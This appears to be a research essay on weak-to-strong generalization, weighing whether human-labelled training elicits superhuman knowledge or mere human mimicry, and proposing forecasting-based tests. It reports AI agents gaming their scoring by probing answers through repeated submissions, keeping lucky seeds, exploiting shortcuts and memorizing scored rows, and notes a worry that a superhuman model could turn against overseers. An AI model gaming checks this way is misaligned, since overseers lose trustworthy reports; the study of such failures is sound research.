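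Both theorems depend on assumptions that an optimist would reject. The first concerns models that earn the maximum reward, whereas the 2023 students beat their supervisors because they fitted the labels imperfectly. The second assumes that training does not favor any one of the models that do equally well, whereas the optimistic premise about salience is that it does. Both theorems also cover only training that depends on what a model does, so developers who can also read its activations may be able to do better. Friedl and colleagues prove that good labels alone are not enough, but they don't estimate how often real training ends in a simulator.

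### How far the 2023 students copied their supervisors

Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation of the supervisor. Students much stronger than their supervisors had begun to move toward imitation, since the students' accuracy fell within a single pass through the data. Overfitting usually means memorizing particular examples, but memorization can't explain a decline that begins before the model has seen any example twice. These students were apparently learning their supervisors' general pattern of mistakes.

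The drop in PGR was smaller on chat preferences, at about 5 points, than on the language tasks. Developers without correct answers could use the weak labels to choose when to stop training, but on the language tasks this still left students about 10 points below their best.

This seems to conflict with the finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors. Both can be true if a large student starts out with much better answers of its own. Imitation can then reduce its accuracy more than a small student's, even though it ends up with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

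The 2025 forum post gives a reason to expect the favourable trend to reverse. A computer must be much more powerful than an old games console to reproduce it exactly. Similarly, a student may have to be far stronger than its supervisor to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, so it would improve on the supervisor when the gap is moderate but mimic it when the gap is very large. The post adds that human students often learn to guess what the teacher wants to hear without being vastly more capable than the teacher. The argument rests on analogy, and the gap in the 2023 experiments was already seven orders of magnitude in compute.

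Human supervisors could be much easier to copy than small language models. GPT-4 had no special training in predicting what its small supervisors would say, but its pretraining text was full of human opinions and errors. The forum post suggests that students would learn mimicry easily if their pretraining text included a lot of the supervisor's output. Researchers could test this with existing models. As another check, Burns and colleagues propose having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model. Their errors would be human, but leakage would remain because adults have written down the answers the children don't know.

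There is already some evidence that other features can be more salient to a model than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets are too easy because they rarely contain such a feature. They used political statements with one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. Although the prompt was about correctness, most of the methods they tried sorted the statements by political leaning.

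Another test gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems and added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution from each pair. Accuracy fell, although the character's opinion carried no information about which solution was correct. None of the methods was reliable across the challenges, including the unsupervised ones and a probe trained on correct labels for an easier task. Combining methods helped only partly.

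Canavan and colleagues name human beliefs as another feature that could be more salient than truth. Their results show that the optimistic premise about salience can fail even on school arithmetic, with a distraction as simple as one character's opinion. They did not train on a weak supervisor's labels, however, so the results don't directly show what human labels would do.

### Replies to the pessimists

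The confidence loss seems to address imitation directly. On the language tasks with large gaps, stopping training at the best point, rather than relying on the weak labels, raised PGR by about 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the loss. A pessimist can reply that if a future model's strongest tendency is to predict what people would say, the loss will reinforce that answer and make the student more confident in its errors.

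Burns and colleagues address leakage with an image experiment. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without category labels. After training on AlexNet's labels, the students were considerably more accurate than AlexNet. This shows that weak labels can draw out a skill that nobody had demonstrated to the model, contrary to the claim that demonstrations are necessary. None of the pessimists discussed here has responded to this experiment, but the natural reply is that the categories were human ones and that people could name the objects themselves. The experiment therefore leaves open whether weak labels can also draw out knowledge that goes beyond what people can recognize.

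The forum post concedes that the pretraining text need not set a strict limit. ChatGPT can give useful answers to questions no one has ever asked, so models like it must be able to extend what they have read to some degree. Weak labels might therefore elicit somewhat superhuman performance. The post objects that this success would depend on how the network happens to generalize, and that the familiar explanation, that the student returns to something it has seen people do, would no longer apply.

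To prevent mimicry, the post proposes making each additional weak label count for less, so that the labels' total influence stays bounded. In the earlier example, this would keep the odds for the simulator from growing without limit. It would not add knowledge of the right answer, and the post predicts no extra superhuman performance from it.

Another reply drops the assumption that weak labels must be enough on their own. Leike, in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, calls using them on tasks that nobody can check a "leap of faith on generalization" and says he is not a fan. He worries that a superhuman model would realize when people were taking the leap, and that this would be a natural time for it to turn against them. Such a model could pass every test on checkable questions and still fail afterwards, for reasons unrelated to simulating people.

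Leike would combine weak-to-strong training with scalable oversight, in which AI assistance helps people judge work they could not judge alone. He would also compare a model's claims with its answers to related questions and with what researchers can read from its internals. A model must be more capable to lie consistently as the number of these checks grows. A human simulator might fail some of them, because people contradict themselves. But where a human error is widespread and coherent, the simulator's answers could be very consistent, and only a check that goes beyond answers, such as reading the model's activations, would have much chance of exposing it.

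Leike also thinks people only need to align models up to about four orders of magnitude beyond human level, measured in effective pretraining compute, and could then have those models align stronger ones. He roughly estimates that plain weak-to-strong training could cover one order of magnitude, the relative ease of judging work rather than producing it could cover one or two, and oversight and other techniques could cover the remaining one or two. On these figures, the plan could succeed even if weak labels stopped working when the gap between supervisor and model became very large. Leike calls the numbers an educated guess, and the 2023 experiments can't confirm them because those experiments never went beyond human knowledge.

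### Strong and modest pessimism

The arguments so far support a strong conclusion and a more modest one. The strong conclusion is that weak human supervision will fail with superhuman models, because they will give the answers humans would give even when they could produce better ones. The modest one is that we can't tell from the experiments whether it will fail.

The strong version of this reading is partly a reconstruction, because none of these writers defends it without qualification. The forum post comes closest. It says that the method clearly stops working at some point and that human-level performance is plausibly the ceiling, but that there is some chance the method will go further. Christiano and colleagues describe a way training could fail but don't estimate how likely it is, and Friedl and colleagues prove that such a failure is possible under their assumptions. A forecast of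 failure also requires the claim that real training will favour the simulator. The overfitting results and the tests with salient distractions give that claim some support, but the evidence is still limited.

Support for the modest version is much broader. Burns and colleagues accept that leakage could make their results too optimistic and that easy imitation could be a bigger problem in future, though they still find the results highly encouraging. Canavan and colleagues criticise the datasets used to test unsupervised methods on similar grounds. Ansh, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, points out that supervised learning relies heavily on labellers who are more capable than the model and may not always work well without them.

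Even the modest version goes too far if it treats the experiments as completely uninformative. They refute the simple view that a student must inherit its supervisor's errors, and the image experiment counts against the claim that a model needs to have seen people demonstrate a skill. But the modest pessimists are right that we can learn almost nothing from these results about knowledge that no person has. Their position makes no prediction about that case, while the strong version predicts that a model trained on human labels will repeat a predictable human mistake even when its own information points to the correct answer.

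## What an observation needs in order to favour one reading over the other

That prediction makes the dispute testable, provided that someone can find questions on which the two readings lead to different results. An observation favours whichever reading made it more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the optimistic reading is true) / P(observation if the pessimistic reading is true)

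You update by multiplying your prior odds on the optimistic reading by this ratio. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. These calculations use the strong version of the pessimistic reading.

Suppose a laboratory reports a PGR of 0.8 on a set of school science questions. An optimist might have given an 80% chance to a score that high. A pessimist might have given 75%, because of pretraining leakage. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07, so someone who started with 50% confidence in the optimistic reading should move to 52%.

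Repeating the experiment on more datasets of the same kind adds less evidence than the number of results suggests. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.07, would multiply to about 1.9, enough to raise a person's confidence in the optimistic reading from 50% to 66%. But these results aren't independent, because if leakage explains the first high score, it probably explains the other nine. A pessimist who has seen one high score therefore already expects the rest.

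### Conditions for a discriminating test

The ratio moves far from 1 only if a model that reports what it knows would score differently from one that reports what people would say, and if researchers can tell which of the two they have. This leads to five conditions:

1. The strong ceiling is higher than the score of the best people. If people do as well as the ceiling, a human simulator can reach it too. An average annotator is too low a standard, because a model may simulate an expert.
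2. The correct answers come from the world or from a proof checker. If human judgement supplies the answer key, a perfect human simulator gets a perfect score.
3. The answers were absent from the training data. Otherwise the student may simply recall them.
4. The researchers fixed the training method before the answers arrived. Otherwise they may, even without meaning to, have chosen the method that fits those answers.
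5. The researchers recorded people's own answers to the same questions. Without them, nobody can distinguish a student that copies people from one that is merely bad at the task.

Late-resolving questions satisfy the third and fourth conditions almost automatically, since nobody has the answers during training. The third condition is harder to meet than it seems when questions already have answers. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 110 mathematical problems that were still open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. For 55 of them, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics. A later model from the same family may have learned from that work, so they exclude such problems separately for each model instead of relying on the date alone.

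To measure how much access to the answers matters, seven AI agents were also tested on 40 of the solved problems. Without outside sources, each agent solved between zero and seven. With live web access, the best agent solved 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution.

The fourth condition matters even when researchers are careful. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their student models against correct answers many times while developing their methods, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process. An automated researcher may be much less careful. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote programs to analyse recordings of Quran recitation, and one type of agent memorized the rows that determined its score. That type of agent stopped doing so when its instructions included a paragraph disclosing a separate, hidden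 test.

An easier alternative to waiting is to use older models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes testing how training generalizes on research problems that people solved after a model's knowledge cutoff, and notes that there are more such problems for weaker models with earlier cutoffs. The drawbacks are that the researchers already know the answers, and that an older model's best possible performance is less likely to exceed that of the best people.

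### A worked example

Imagine 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers arrive after training. People get 60% right, and a strong model trained on correct labels gets 80%. The same model trained on people's answers could end up at 62% or at 77%. The two PGRs are

(62 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.10 and (77 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.85

To turn these into likelihood ratios, each side has to state in advance how likely it thinks each range of results is. The percentages below are invented, but they allow for either side being right in general and wrong about this task.

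| Result | Probability on the optimistic reading | Probability on the pessimistic reading | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR below 0.25 | 10% | 75% | 0.13 |
| PGR from 0.25 to 0.75 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| PGR above 0.75 | 60% | 5% | 12 |

Someone who starts at even odds would give the optimistic reading a 12% chance if the student scored 62%, and a 92% chance if it scored 77%. A score of 70% would move them only to 60%, so the test can also be uninformative.

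Neither reading implies an exact score, and most of the uncertainty is about whether this task resembles the ones that matter. Assuming that the student would score exactly 60% if it copies people and 80% if elicitation works perfectly gives a much larger ratio, but it overstates the evidence. Under that assumption, 77 correct answers out of 100 would favour the optimistic reading by about 500 to 1. Adding questions reduces only the sampling error, which for a score of 77% is about 8 percentage points either way with 100 questions and under 3 with 1,000.

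The score of 62% is ambiguous until the researchers compare the student's answers with the answers people gave. People were right on 600 questions and wrong on 400. The next table shows three students the experiment could produce.

| Student | Correct where people were right (of 600) | Correct where people were wrong (of 400) | Accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people | 580 | 40 | 62% | 94% |
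| Learned the task badly | 372 | 248 | 62% | 52% |
| Mostly elicited | 530 | 240 | 77% | 69% |

The top two students have the same PGR, but only the one that copies people, repeating 360 of their 400 mistakes, behaves as the pessimistic reading predicts. The student that learned the task badly is no better on the questions people got right than on the others, which suggests a failure of training. The most informative figure is therefore accuracy on the 400 questions that people got wrong, compared with the ceiling's accuracy on them.

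### Other explanations for the same scores

A student that beats its human supervisors may only have averaged out their mistakes. If each person is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer of 25 people is right about 85% of the time. A student that learned only to give the majority answer would then beat the 80% ceiling in the example. Real people share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller, but the human baseline should still be the accuracy of the pooled answer. Averaging cannot help on questions that the pooled answer gets wrong.

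The type of error in a supervisor's labels can have a large effect, as Burns and colleagues showed with artificial supervisors. One supervisor had only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, and it barely improved on them. When they replaced those labels with correct answers, flipping enough at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student did substantially better than the labels it was trained on.

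One of the 2023 experiments made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, as "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Of the 2023 experiments, this came closest to the pessimists' scenario, and the students copied the supervisor's verdicts. But reading a verdict from the prompt is much easier than predicting what a person would think, so the result is an extreme case.

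Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a related result for a simplified model. Let d be the distance between the student's parameters and the correct ones. Close enough to the correct ones, the pull of training towards them is at least

μd² − φd

where μ depends on the task and φ measures the systematic bias that the weak labels introduce. The expression is positive only while d is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 2 and φ is 0.4, the guarantee of further improvement ends at a distance of 0.2, however many labels there are. Errors that cancel out on average don't add to φ, but shared human misconceptions would.

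The ceiling can also be misleading, since it may not reflect all of the model's knowledge. If better training would have reached 90% in the example, the student at 77% would have recovered 17 of 30 points, for a PGR of 0.57 instead of 0.85. In the simplified model of Yao, Wang and colleagues, a large network without pretraining learns essentially nothing even from correct labels and scores below its weak supervisor, so PGR is not meaningful. The best safeguard is to try several training methods and use the highest score as the ceiling.

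With late-resolving questions, researchers cannot measure the ceiling until the answers arrive. They would have to keep a frozen copy of the original model, then train it on half of the resolved questions and test it on the rest. But correct labels can teach the model things it did not know. In that case, the ceiling would overstate its latent knowledge, and a student could fall short of the ceiling even if elicitation had worked perfectly.

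A student can also learn during training, so a score of 77% may reflect a skill it acquired from patterns in people's labels. That would be good news for human supervision, but it would be little evidence of whether people can draw out what a model already knows. One check is to repeat the experiment on versions of the model saved earlier in pretraining, as Yao, Wang and colleagues did with hundreds of versions from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early versions failed to surpass their supervisors, and success appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining.

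This suggests that the gains depend on what pretraining supplies. It doesn't completely rule out learning, because a better-trained model may also learn more from the same labels. Yao, Wang and colleagues note that other theoretical work finds weak-to-strong gains without any pretraining, which come from the network's design or from limits on how closely it can fit the labels.

A model may score poorly on a test because it doesn't know the answers. Both readings predict this, so the result doesn't favour either one unless the model's ceiling is clearly above human performance. Low effort can also look like a lack of ability. The strongest agents tested on *OpenFrontiers*, for example, often gave up on hard problems long before their time ran out.

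A model's confidence is not reliable evidence of its knowledge. Canavan and colleagues mixed school maths problems with political claims that have no factual answer. Many of the elicitation methods they tested produced confidence at least as high on the political claims as on the maths problems.

A more direct approach is to train the model to predict whether it knows an answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to do this by comparing its answers with correct ones on existing datasets. It predicted a 99.6% chance that it knew the answer to a question about uncontrolled cell division, and a 13% chance for one about the movement of the Earth's plates. The predictions carried over to other subjects and harder questions, but people knew the answers to all of them. Using the predictions on questions beyond human knowledge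 raises the same problem of generalization.

A method may also fail because it relies on assumptions that hold only on tidy datasets. The 2023 confidence loss assumed that half the answers were yes, but nobody knows that proportion for a set of unresolved questions. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious, with training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The unsupervised methods did poorly even on the balanced set and often did worse on the others. A failure caused by such assumptions counts against the method more than against the optimistic reading.

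### Do current benchmarks contain only what people already know?

Ordinary people can do most of the tasks in the usual weak-to-strong datasets. The 22 language tasks of 2023 include reading comprehension, everyday physical reasoning, grammar, moral judgements and the sentiment of tweets, and people's judgements supply many of the answer keys. Later work has used the same material. Lang, Huang and Li used three of those datasets. With GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter model, their best method recovered 65% of the gap on science questions, 15% on yes-or-no reading questions and 35% on questions about everyday situations. These results are useful for comparing methods, but all three are consistent with both readings.

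The chess puzzles are a partial exception, because they meet the condition about the source of the answers but not the one about the ceiling. The best move depends on the position and the rules, not on anyone's opinion. The games in GPT-4's pretraining data also recorded the moves players made, which were not always the best. However, people solve these puzzles, and the website rates each puzzle's difficulty by how well they do.

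Wen and colleagues' test of guessing bloggers' gender is the closest match to the worked example. The student's PGR is 0.96 if people count as the supervisor, but the student learned from the model's own labels instead of people's. The answers had also been public for years, so the test fails the condition about training data as well.

Outside weak-to-strong research, even very hard benchmarks usually contain known answers. *OpenFrontiers* makes this point about FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, three collections of expert-written questions whose authors knew the answers in advance. But several newer collections consist of questions that nobody had answered:

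- Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, took 500 unsolved questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The best model's answers passed an initial screening on 15% of them, and people have since confirmed that some of those answers are correct.
- Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenProblemBench*, selected 82 unresolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest solve rate, at 14%.
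- *OpenFrontiers* has 90 mathematical problems that are still open, alongside its 110 solved ones. It states each problem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and counts a solution only if two independent checkers accept it.

The statement is therefore false as a general claim about AI benchmarks. However, these collections do not settle the dispute, because they test whether a model can solve a problem, with no weak supervisor to surpass and no strong ceiling for comparison. They also differ in how solutions are judged. *OpenProblemBench* uses four AI models to judge each solution without a reference answer, and these models could share human misconceptions, a problem that a proof checker avoids.

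Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, warn that where correct answers don't exist, an inadequate method may show no sign of failure until the consequences are catastrophic. They give the example of using elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Testing a method on questions whose answers become known later is one way to catch at least some of these failures.

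### AI agents that search for better methods

Both readings allow for a PGR close to 1, so even a nearly perfect score can do little to separate them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a model with 4 billion parameters using one with 0.5 billion, and raised PGR on chat preferences from 0.23 to 0.97. The "correct" answers on that task are judgements about which reply is better, so a model that predicted human judgements perfectly would do very well on it.

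The agents' methods are still informative about how elicitation can work. One method, which reached 0.93, searched the strong model for an internal direction that separates better replies from worse ones, and used the weak labels to decide which end of the direction meant "better" and which examples to rely on. It then adjusted the model so that its answers were confident and stayed the same when the two replies swapped places. Another method, which reached 0.78, estimated how reliable each weak label was and used the strong model's initial prediction where that estimate was low.

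These designs fit the optimistic idea that labels mainly identify the task, but, like the confidence loss, they would also strengthen a model's tendency to predict what people would say.

The search also violated the condition that the method be fixed in advance. Agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the researchers acknowledge that this turned the test set into a tool for choosing methods. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether PGR rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

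Agents also found ways to avoid the intended problem. On the maths task, they could choose the most common answer to a question, which was often right. On the coding task, they could identify which model had written a solution and how often that model was correct, or run the code. Anthropic reports that it detected these hacks and disqualified the entries. But on both tasks, methods that exploited such patterns also did well on separate test sets of harder or newer problems, so changing the test questions does not always expose them.

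A long search makes a high score more likely under both readings, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. Using questions whose answers become known only after the agents finish would remove much of this problem, because the scoring system would have no answers to reveal while they worked. The agents could develop a method on old questions, and the researchers could then freeze it and apply it to new ones.

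### What each reading predicts

Five kinds of evidence could meet most of the conditions. Each compares a student trained on people's labels with the same model trained on correct labels, and the predictions assume that the strong ceiling is well above human performance.

| Kind of evidence | Optimistic reading | Pessimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of events that have not yet happened | The student's forecasts are nearly as accurate as the ceiling's, including where most human forecasters turn out to be wrong | The student's forecasts stay close to people's and share their errors |
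| Results of experiments and proofs that nobody yet knows | The student predicts results better than the experts who labelled its training data | The student repeats the experts' expectations, even where the ceiling does better |
| Questions on which most people are wrong | The student gives the correct answer although its labels favour the popular one | The student gives the popular answer, although the model has the information to correct it |
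| Systems whose skill did not come from human examples | Weak labels recover about as much of the gap as they do for skills found in human text | Weak labels recover little, because the system has no human demonstrations to fall back on |
| Skills learned by reinforcement learning | Weak labels draw out the added skill as well as what the model learned from text | Weak labels draw out roughly the skill the model had before reinforcement learning |

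## Forecasts of events that have not yet happened

A question such as "Will the central bank cut interest rates in March?" has no answer yet when researchers train a model, and the answer it later gets doesn't depend on what anybody believed. People's answers are also easy to collect. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Forecasting questions therefore meet four of the five conditions for a discriminating test with little extra work. It is doubtful whether they meet the remaining condition, which is that the strong ceiling must be higher than the best people's score.

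### The Brier score

Forecasters give probabilities, so counting right answers isn't enough. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, introduced a benchmark made up entirely of questions about the future, and scored yes-or-no forecasts with the standard measure:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

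If the event's real chance is p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

In the expected score, p(1 − p) is the part due to chance, which no forecaster can avoid, and (f − p)² is the part due to the forecaster's own error. Forecasters therefore do best on average by giving their honest estimate. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22, so an error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01.

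Luck can easily hide differences that small. The company Good Judgment sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters average 0.086 over 16 races and Polymarket averages 0.101, assuming the Democrat wins the one undecided race. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and the market gave 43%. Those forecasts score 0.230 and 0.325, so this race accounts for about two-fifths of the overall gap.

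### Training on crowd forecasts and on outcomes

A weak-to-strong experiment with forecasts would use the crowd as the weak supervisor:

1. Take a model whose pretraining ended before some date, and gather questions that opened and resolved after it. For each one, keep the crowd's forecast, the outcome, and the news available when the crowd made its forecast.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the crowd's forecasts. This copy is the student.
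3. Fine-tune another copy on the outcomes of the same questions. This copy provides the strong ceiling.
4. Have both copies forecast events that are still in the future, without showing them any crowd forecasts. Record the crowd's forecasts for comparison.
5. Score all three once the events have resolved.

The PGR formula needs no change. If the crowd scores 0.100, the ceiling 0.080 and the student 0.085, PGR is (0.085 − 0.100) / (0.080 − 0.100) = 0.75.

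With more training, a human simulator's forecasts on new questions should move closer to the crowd's, and its Brier score should approach 0.100. A model that reports its own estimates would differ from the crowd wherever it had better information, usually in the same direction as the copy trained on outcomes. Researchers could compare these differences before any of the events had resolved, but they would need the outcomes to tell whether the differences were improvements.

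A student could also outperform the crowd just by averaging out random errors in the crowd's labels, so the two readings differ only where the crowd is wrong in a predictable way.

Crowds do have such biases, but they may be confined to certain subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million resolved questions found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts of AI progress may also be biased. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

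The best AI forecasters made the same mistake as people. This could be because they were simulating human opinion or because they had no better information than people did. Without copies of these systems trained on outcomes, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

### The closest existing studies

Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Several studies train models on outcomes, and at least one trains them on market prices, but none described here trains one copy of a model on each kind of label for the same questions and then scores both copies on later events.

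The closest study is an Oxford master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026). Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading and had another model summarize the relevant news, then trained small models with reinforcement learning, rewarding forecasts close to the market price. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.66 to −0.42 on a measure of agreement with the market, where higher is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62.

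This shows that a small model can learn to predict a crowd's opinion from a few paragraphs of news. But Levy scored the models against prices, so a perfect simulator of the crowd would have gotten the best score, and the result can't show whether any model had knowledge that the market lacked. Models of different sizes ended up with about the same scores, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries.

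Levy also tried training on outcomes, with different questions and a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia articles. Those models ended up answering 50% to everything. A simpler experiment suggests why. Levy took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. A model rewarded for getting close to that percentage was right about 75% of the time after 512 examples. A model rewarded based on a single random draw with that chance, recorded as 0 or 100, was right about 65% of the time. A model rewarded only for the format of its answers was right about 67.5% of the time, so rewards based on random draws worked slightly worse than rewards with no information about the right answer.

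In an October 2026 note, Levy says that the outcome-based results are weaker because the training algorithm had a flaw that other researchers later showed causes overconfidence when outcomes are random. The basic difficulty remains that each outcome, though a correct label, contains little information about the probability the model should have given.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that market prices are the better labels when the training data contain few similar events, and that outcomes are better when the data contain many. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time and the crowd always says 65%. The crowd's squared error is 0.0025. The average of n outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, so it becomes more accurate than the crowd after 84 similar events. With fewer events, the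 copy trained on outcomes could forecast worse than the student, in which case its score would be useless as a ceiling.

Lee and colleagues also argue that a model trained only on market prices will struggle to beat the market. This is close to the pessimistic forecast, but they didn't train a model to test it. They recommend using both market prices and outcomes as labels, and describe earlier work that did so by accepting any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. Training on both may produce better forecasters, but it can't show what crowd forecasts alone would have elicited.

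Outcome training works with enough data and a suitable reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model receives the negative of its Brier score as its reward. Lee and colleagues report that training of this kind improved such a model's score from 0.214 to 0.197, level with OpenAI's o1. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 50,000 forecasting questions and 2,000 resolved ones from the platform Metaculus. On the open-ended questions, a reward that combined accuracy with the Brier score worked better than the Brier score alone.

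Training can also use live events. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an AI agent forecasts open questions and receives its reward once they resolve. Its forecasts on a set of 500 questions improved over eight days of training. *AlphaBet* (2026) includes a proof that, under stated assumptions, a model that earned the highest possible reward in such training would also be the best possible forecaster, but the proof doesn't guarantee that real training produces such a model.

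One result suggests that the ceiling could still be too low. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), models learned to predict the outcomes of markets from their trading histories. On a benchmark of 120 markets, none of the models had a Brier score as good as that of the latest market price. But these models saw trading data and a description of the market, so a language model that can read the news might do better.

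The data for a direct comparison already exist. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) collects Polymarket events that opened and resolved between June 2025 and June 2026, with their daily prices and outcomes. It leaves out thinly traded markets, whose prices are less reliable, and events where the market was already almost certain of the right answer. Researchers could use the earlier events' prices as one set of labels and their outcomes as the other, and keep the later events for a first test.

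### True-or-false statements about probabilities

Many elicitation methods produce true-or-false judgements rather than probabilities, and their confidence scores are often unreliable. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger has suggested asking the model to judge statements such as "the probability that this event will happen is between 40% and 50%". The forecast is the range in the statement that the model judges to be true, so the method doesn't need well-calibrated confidence.

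This would let researchers apply Internal Coherence Maximization to forecasts. Statements about probabilities constrain each other in useful ways, because a probability above 60% is also above 50%, and the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. The confidence loss would fit less well, because it assumes that half the statements are true, and with ten ranges only one in ten is. Researchers could restore the balance by using statements of the form "the probability is above x%" with carefully chosen thresholds.

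The suggestion has two weaknesses as a test of the readings. First, no single outcome can prove that a probability was between 40% and 50%, so researchers have to check whether 40% to 50% of the events given that range happen. Second, in human writing, "the probability" of an event often means the market price or an expert's estimate. A model could give that figure because the statement seems to be about it, even if the model's own estimate is different.

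### How good AI forecasters are

The crowd-label experiment needs a model that can forecast better than people, and AI systems have only recently caught up. Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the professionals gave it. A score of 0 is a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

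| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the summer, four individual professionals still beat every individual bot. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, which at least rules out one easy form of copying.

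The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above that median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

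Good Judgment objects to the human forecasts used in this comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters, who made their predictions in July 2024, worked largely alone and with little updating, whereas teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

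Other contests suggest that the best systems and the best people are close. In the spring Metaculus Cup, which is open to both, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot was leading the summer cup on 20 August. By November, Alexander had concluded that AI forecasters equal or beat top people on traditional questions. But the experts he consulted thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

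### Most ForecastBench entries do worse than the market price

ForecastBench shows its entrants the market price, so parity on its leaderboard doesn't show that AI systems forecast independently. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. The company also cites a *Financial Times* test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system matched the market and, according to its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Using the market price is sensible if the goal is a good forecast, but the resulting forecast is little evidence of what the model knows.

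In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) compares 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because some of 527 entries would beat the market by luck.

Two forecasters came close. Cassi's system had an average Brier score 0.022 below the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 below. Each difference is significant when tested alone, and Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled out these two forecasters beforehand. This is some evidence that both added information beyond the market price, but both intervals are wide and nearly reach zero.

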